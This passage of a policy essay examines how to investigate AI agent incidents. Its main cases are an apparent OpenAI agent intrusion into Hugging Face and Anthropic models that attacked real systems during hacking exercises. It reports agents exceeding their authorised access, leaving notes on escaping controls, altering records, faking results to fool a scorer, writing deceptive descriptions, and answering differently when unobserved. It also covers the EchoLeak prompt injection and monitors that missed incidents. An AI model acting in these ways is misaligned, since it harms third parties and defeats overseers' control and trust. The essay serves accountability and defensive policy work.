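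Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed penalising the maker of an AI writing tool for deception its customers might commit with it. The two positions are consistent because the toolmaker would have been penalised for other people's choices, whereas OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The FTC can act against unfair practices without proving that a company intended harm. But it needs to show that consumers suffered substantial injury they couldn't reasonably avoid. That could be difficult here, since the main victim was a company and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

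Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins likewise told Straight Arrow that the offence lies in knowingly hacking a website. OpenAI intended to run a hacking test, but nothing it has published suggests that anyone there intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Prosecutors would have a better case if internal records showed that someone knew agents were breaking into other companies and let them continue.

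A negligence claim wouldn't require intent, and the missed warnings would be central to it. California bans the autonomy defence, so OpenAI couldn't argue in that state's courts that the agents had acted alone. But Hugging Face, the most obvious plaintiff, may never sue, since its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

Some proposals would remove the need to prove carelessness. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues for treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, a label courts apply to activities such as blasting with explosives. Whoever carries out such an activity pays for the damage, however careful they were. Hugging Face could then recover its losses without proving who had ignored which warning. But such a case might never reveal those facts.

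The SAFE AI Act, proposed in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The Hugging Face intrusion closely fits that description. In early December, the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

### The official inquiries

State officials acted first. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid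 growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries in Montana and Florida.

Delaware was the latest state to act. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported the state's subpoena on November 2. Delaware's justice department had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chair, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him citing "new, disturbing evidence". *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the leadership's decisions "reckless". The published evidence doesn't establish recklessness in the just-culture sense, because it shows that some employees saw warnings but not that the leaders did.

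The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan reports that the investigation also covers METR. Two METR staff members helped write the main outside account of the incident.

In early November, nearly all public knowledge of the incident still came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The subpoenas could reveal the emails and approvals behind the July 7 restart, including what the people who approved it had been told.

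## What would an AI incident investigation need in order to judge both the model and the people?

An AI agent usually leaves a detailed record of its work, including its instructions, its reasoning and every command it ran. The people who deployed it may leave only a few emails and a message allowing a test to resume. An investigator who relies on the evidence that is easiest to collect will therefore learn much more about the agent than about the people.

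### Records of what the agent did

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a framework for tracing why an agent failed, modelled partly on HFACS. They divide the causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include the training data, the training methods, the standing instructions known as the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
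- Contextual factors come from the particular job: the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the job. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice incorrectly. The term covers only visible behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

Applied to the PocketOS deletion, the framework looks like this:

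| Group | In the PocketOS case | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training hadn't reliably taught the model to stop before an irreversible step | Training documentation, logs of changes to the model, records from the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | A token in an unrelated file could delete live data | The user's instructions, what each tool returned, the permissions attached to each tool |
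| Cognitive errors | The agent apparently didn't check what the volume contained | The agent's reasoning, replies and commands |

Without these records, an investigator may be unable to distinguish between failures that need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden instructions apart from the user's request, or it may have recognised them as suspect and followed them anyway. Public information isn't enough to determine which happened, but the full prompts and the model's reasoning might be.

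Companies also have to keep the records until someone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers choose to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep records for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and store records longer for risky uses such as financial decisions.

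An investigation may need records that are more than a month old. An OpenAI team noticed its agents' message board around May 26, 2026, but the company didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20, about 55 days later. If OpenAI had deleted its internal test records after 30 days, the earliest evidence would have been gone before anyone knew it mattered.

### Records of what people decided

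Ezell and colleagues' list of records covers the agent, its software and its tools, but it has no entry for the alerts that staff received or the decisions they approved. Sidhu and colleagues fill part of this gap by recommending that companies also preserve their approval and escalation procedures. For an incident like OpenAI's, an investigator would need to know at least:

- who gave the agents access to each system, and whether that person knew what else the agents could reach from there
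- who turned off a filter or left out a monitor, why, and for how long
- who received each alert, when they read it, and what they did next
- who approved a restart, what they knew about earlier warnings, and whether anyone objected

The distinction between fault and misconduct depends mostly on what the approver knew. A manager who restarted OpenAI's tests on July 7 without hearing about the message board may have been at fault for not asking more questions. One who knew about it, understood the danger and restarted the tests anyway may have been reckless, but the agents' transcripts would look the same in both cases.

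A company can create most of these records with little effort by requiring a name and a short reason whenever someone disables a safeguard or restarts a stopped test. The reasons won't always be candid, because people who expect an investigator to read them may write defensively or settle the matter by phone, but investigators can use even a defensive entry to identify whom to interview.

Companies' own accounts are often vague about who did what. Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that an invented target in one exercise had the same web address as a real site. In a small fraction of cases, models considered attacking it. The company attributed the match to "human oversight", meaning a mistake. Like Amazon's "user error", the phrase leaves out who chose the address and whether anyone was supposed to check it.

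### Rerunning the model

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can mislead, as Anthropic learned in 2026. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In its reasoning, Claude repeatedly described the targets as simulated, so Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It called the incidents closer to operational failures.

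Anthropic later withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have inferred so much from Claude's stated beliefs. The new evidence came partly from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript, change the information it sees, and check whether it acts differently. If they also rerun the unedited transcript many times, they can distinguish the effect of the edit from ordinary variation.

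The results differed between the models:

- Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
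- An internal research model had called off its attack once it realised that the target was real. In most reruns it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Resampling is a but-for test that investigators can't perform on people. They can't, for example, rerun the Ethiopian pilots' flight with one fewer alarm. The test can also reveal a human contribution. Anthropic's instructions never specified which systems were in scope, and the result for Opus 4.7 suggests that this omission mattered. Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation looks much less like a cause, at least when the model could still hold that belief despite strong hints to the contrary.

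Anthropic also tried something close to a substitution test. It showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the work that had led up to them. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently while pursuing its task.

When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do to a real company. Anthropic also searched its training data and found no single root cause.

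Questioning a model afterwards gives even weaker evidence. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about what it had known, and was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the reply. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets weren't real. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, was more cautious about an incident in its own testing, saying it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

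In its revised account, Anthropic attributes the incidents more to the model and less to the test environment than it first did. This doesn't excuse whoever misconfigured the environment, since the company still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators can do this work only if a company lets them. In late July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. METR then agreed terms with OpenAI for a much smaller inquiry, which METR and Redwood Research carried out.

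| | METR's proposal | The terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Models | Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, with the right to request more |
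| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |

OpenAI set the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was reasonable, but it was also the most likely to direct attention towards the people who created the test.

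Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Shutting down a model that had attacked another company was sensible, but it meant nobody could repeat the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's explanation. An encrypted copy should at least allow a later test in an isolated setting.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. In return, the investigators could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to their conclusions, and they stated that it hadn't. This is a useful protection because readers who can't see what was removed at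 least learn whether the investigators thought it mattered.

The investigators wanted other companies to invite outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

The investigators needed so much computing because there was too much to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which contained some serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.

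GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to take the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they couldn't rule it out. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been a useful check.

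The agents under investigation had also altered some of the records, so the investigators tested how complete their evidence was. They chose 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. After a third visit, they concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

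The agreed scope left several questions unanswered:

- Did training teach the agents to behave this way? A researcher said that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they treated one another's requests as instructions. The investigators couldn't pursue this.
- Would the filters that OpenAI had turned off have stopped the attack? The investigators thought that the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but assessing this was out of scope.
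- Did OpenAI's staff respond properly to the warnings, and who approved the restart?
- Was OpenAI's own report accurate? The investigators didn't see it before publication.

Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of human fault. OpenAI's technical report discusses safeguards, but the company was assessing itself.

Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its own incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The arrangement helped before METR had finished any work, because staff gathering material for it found a set of exercises with internet access that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. The set contained a fourth incident. A wider search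 of about 481 million transcripts then found no other incidents as serious.

### Evidence from the other side

The organisation that an agent attacks has its own logs, which the developer doesn't control. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder. An investigator can compare such logs with the agents' transcripts and look for actions that appear in only one of them.

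In a smaller incident in October 2026, AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff during an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models. Both organizations published accounts of the incident. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and reports that the agents reached no private data.

Accounts from both the tester and the target are valuable because the tester has the instructions and the agents' reasoning, while the target knows what reached its servers. Neither is neutral, since the tester may want to show that it tested responsibly and the target may want to show that its security held. A false claim by one is much easier to spot when the other has also published an account.

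### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the three laws define the term identically. Three of the four categories in that definition require actual harm, such as bodily injury after a developer loses control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

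The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so only this fourth category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the incident might meet parts of the definition but doubted it met all of them. The evidence published since then doesn't settle the matter. The agents faked records to fool the test's automated scorer, and it's unclear whether that counts as deceiving the developer. California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

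Arnold and Llerena point out that this kind of rule is circular. The law requires a report only if the model was deceptive, but the company may need a thorough investigation to find that out.

Reporting deadlines vary. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require a report within 72 hours once its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The EU's definition is broader than the American one because it includes serious damage to property or the environment and some violations of fundamental rights. But like the American one, it depends mainly on harm that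 has already happened.

None of these rules appears to require an independent investigation of an incident. The American state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules don't require outsiders to investigate. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might examine an incident during the annual audit, but an incident wouldn't trigger an audit.

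### The Medicare portal breach

Another gap is the delay before a government learns of an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

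The breach had such small effects that it probably wouldn't meet any of the harm-based definitions in the American laws. Even if it did, California's law would require the report to go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would be little help to the people running the portal. They needed to know about the breach so that they could change passwords, check what the agent had seen, and save their logs from routine deletion.

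Companies should have separate duties to tell the victim and to tell a regulator, each with its own deadline. A company can warn the victim as soon as it has good reason to suspect a breach, and explain the causes to the regulator later.

How much blame a three-month delay deserves depends on when OpenAI's staff recognised what had happened. If they discovered the breach only in September, the main failure was in detection, but if someone knew in June and chose to stay silent, that would be much closer to misconduct.

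### GovAI's seven proposals

In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended seven changes to the American and European rules. The research organisation wants governments to:

1. require reports of near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
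4. make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting
7. require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. An outside reader might have drawn a broader lesson from Knight Capital's earlier, smaller loss than the firm's managers did. But a report can come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's responders found out on June 27 that agents were misusing an internal service. Under a 15-day reporting deadline, the company could have waited until July 12, a day after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A duty to report near misses would have prevented that intrusion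 only if it had also made OpenAI investigate sooner.

The proposal to cover internal use applies directly to the incident, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. The proposal on identifying agents addresses a more basic problem, which is that investigators can't ask a company to save its logs if they don't know which company to ask. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series on agents' activity on the public internet, includes a case from October in which agents may have been searching archives of historical newspapers. Neither the model nor its operator is known.

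Specifying what data to preserve seems the most worthwhile of the seven, because every later inquiry depends on it. Lawmakers should include records of human decisions as well as the agents' transcripts. Independent investigation would be a bigger change, but its usefulness depends on who sets the scope. A law that let the company choose the dates and questions could produce many more reports like METR and Redwood's, which provide useful information about agents but almost none about managers.

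The SEC set a precedent for the last proposal when it required Knight to hire an outside consultant. Without such checks, a company can report a fault as fixed but leave it in place for years, as a predecessor of TD Securities apparently did.

### Cost, secrecy and immunity

Near misses could be very common. METR's May 2026 report on internal agents documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, and fully investigating each one could take months. A presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency, lists two related pitfalls: deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and rules that accidentally trigger a duty to report.

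To keep costs down, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a simple notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the emergency, and could combine less urgent events in periodic reports. This makes sense as long as companies must stop deleting records once they send the first notice. Expensive independent investigations can then be reserved for cases with serious harm, or for near misses where agents escaped their limits and staff didn't notice.

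Secrecy is harder to deal with, because logs can contain personal data, trade secrets and details of unfixed security flaws. Ezell and colleagues would let companies remove sensitive material from the initial report but give investigators fuller logs on request. That seems a fair compromise for technical details, but it works less well for decisions, since a company could also claim that the name of the person who approved a restart is confidential. An investigator from outside the company should decide what to withhold, and should at least describe what is missing, as METR and Redwood did.

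Companies that volunteer information currently face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, as Arnold and Llerena note. Safe harbours could address this problem, but the objection to them is that a company could escape the consequences of serious negligence by reporting it first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes combining protection from liability with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

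A narrower protection, closer to NASA's scheme for pilots, would be safer. It could stop regulators from using a prompt, honest report as evidence against the company that filed it, but still let them collect the underlying logs and emails. Victims could still sue. Employees who report a problem deserve stronger protection than their company, because they have more to lose and usually had less control over the decisions.

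### A protocol for judging the model and the people

The steps below combine methods from aviation, finance and public inquiries with lessons from recent AI incidents. They are not an existing standard. Investigators should complete all the tests in steps 3 to 6, even if the first seems to explain the harm, because a defective model and a negligent manager can both be but-for causes.

1. **Stop, warn and preserve.** The company stops the agents and warns anyone they may have harmed. It copies the transcripts, the exact version of the model, the alerts and the staff's messages to a place that the agents can't reach. Someone who had no part in the events controls the copies.
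2. **Build one timeline.** Investigators set out what the agents did beside what each person knew at that moment. They check it against logs from the victim or another outside party.
3. **Test the model.** They rerun it from several points before the harm, changing one piece of information at a time, and then put a different model in the same position. If the original model still does harm where others stop, its tendencies are probably a cause. They then ask who designed the training that produced those tendencies, and what warnings those people had.
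4. **Test the safeguards.** For each filter, monitor and permission, they ask whether the version available at the time would have prevented or reduced the harm. A monitor counts as effective only if someone would have acted on its alert.
5. **Judge the front-line operators.** These include the engineers running the agents and the staff who respond to alerts. Investigators establish what each person could see, and whether they had the time and authority to step in. They then ask comparable people, without revealing the outcome, what they would have done.
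6. **Judge the managers.** The same questions apply to whoever set the permissions, staffing and deadlines, or approved a restart. The comparison should include people from outside the company, who may not share its habits. Earlier warnings and the cost of the missing precaution matter most here.
7. **Refer possible misconduct elsewhere.** If someone seems to have hidden a danger, lied about it or knowingly accepted it, a separate body with legal powers takes over that question. It collects its own evidence, and hears the person's answer before making a finding.
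8. **Publish and follow up.** The report gives the causes without dividing them into percentages. It states who chose the scope, who paid, and which tests the investigators couldn't perform. If they had no access to the model or to the managers, they leave that part of the verdict open. Someone independent returns within a year to check the repairs.
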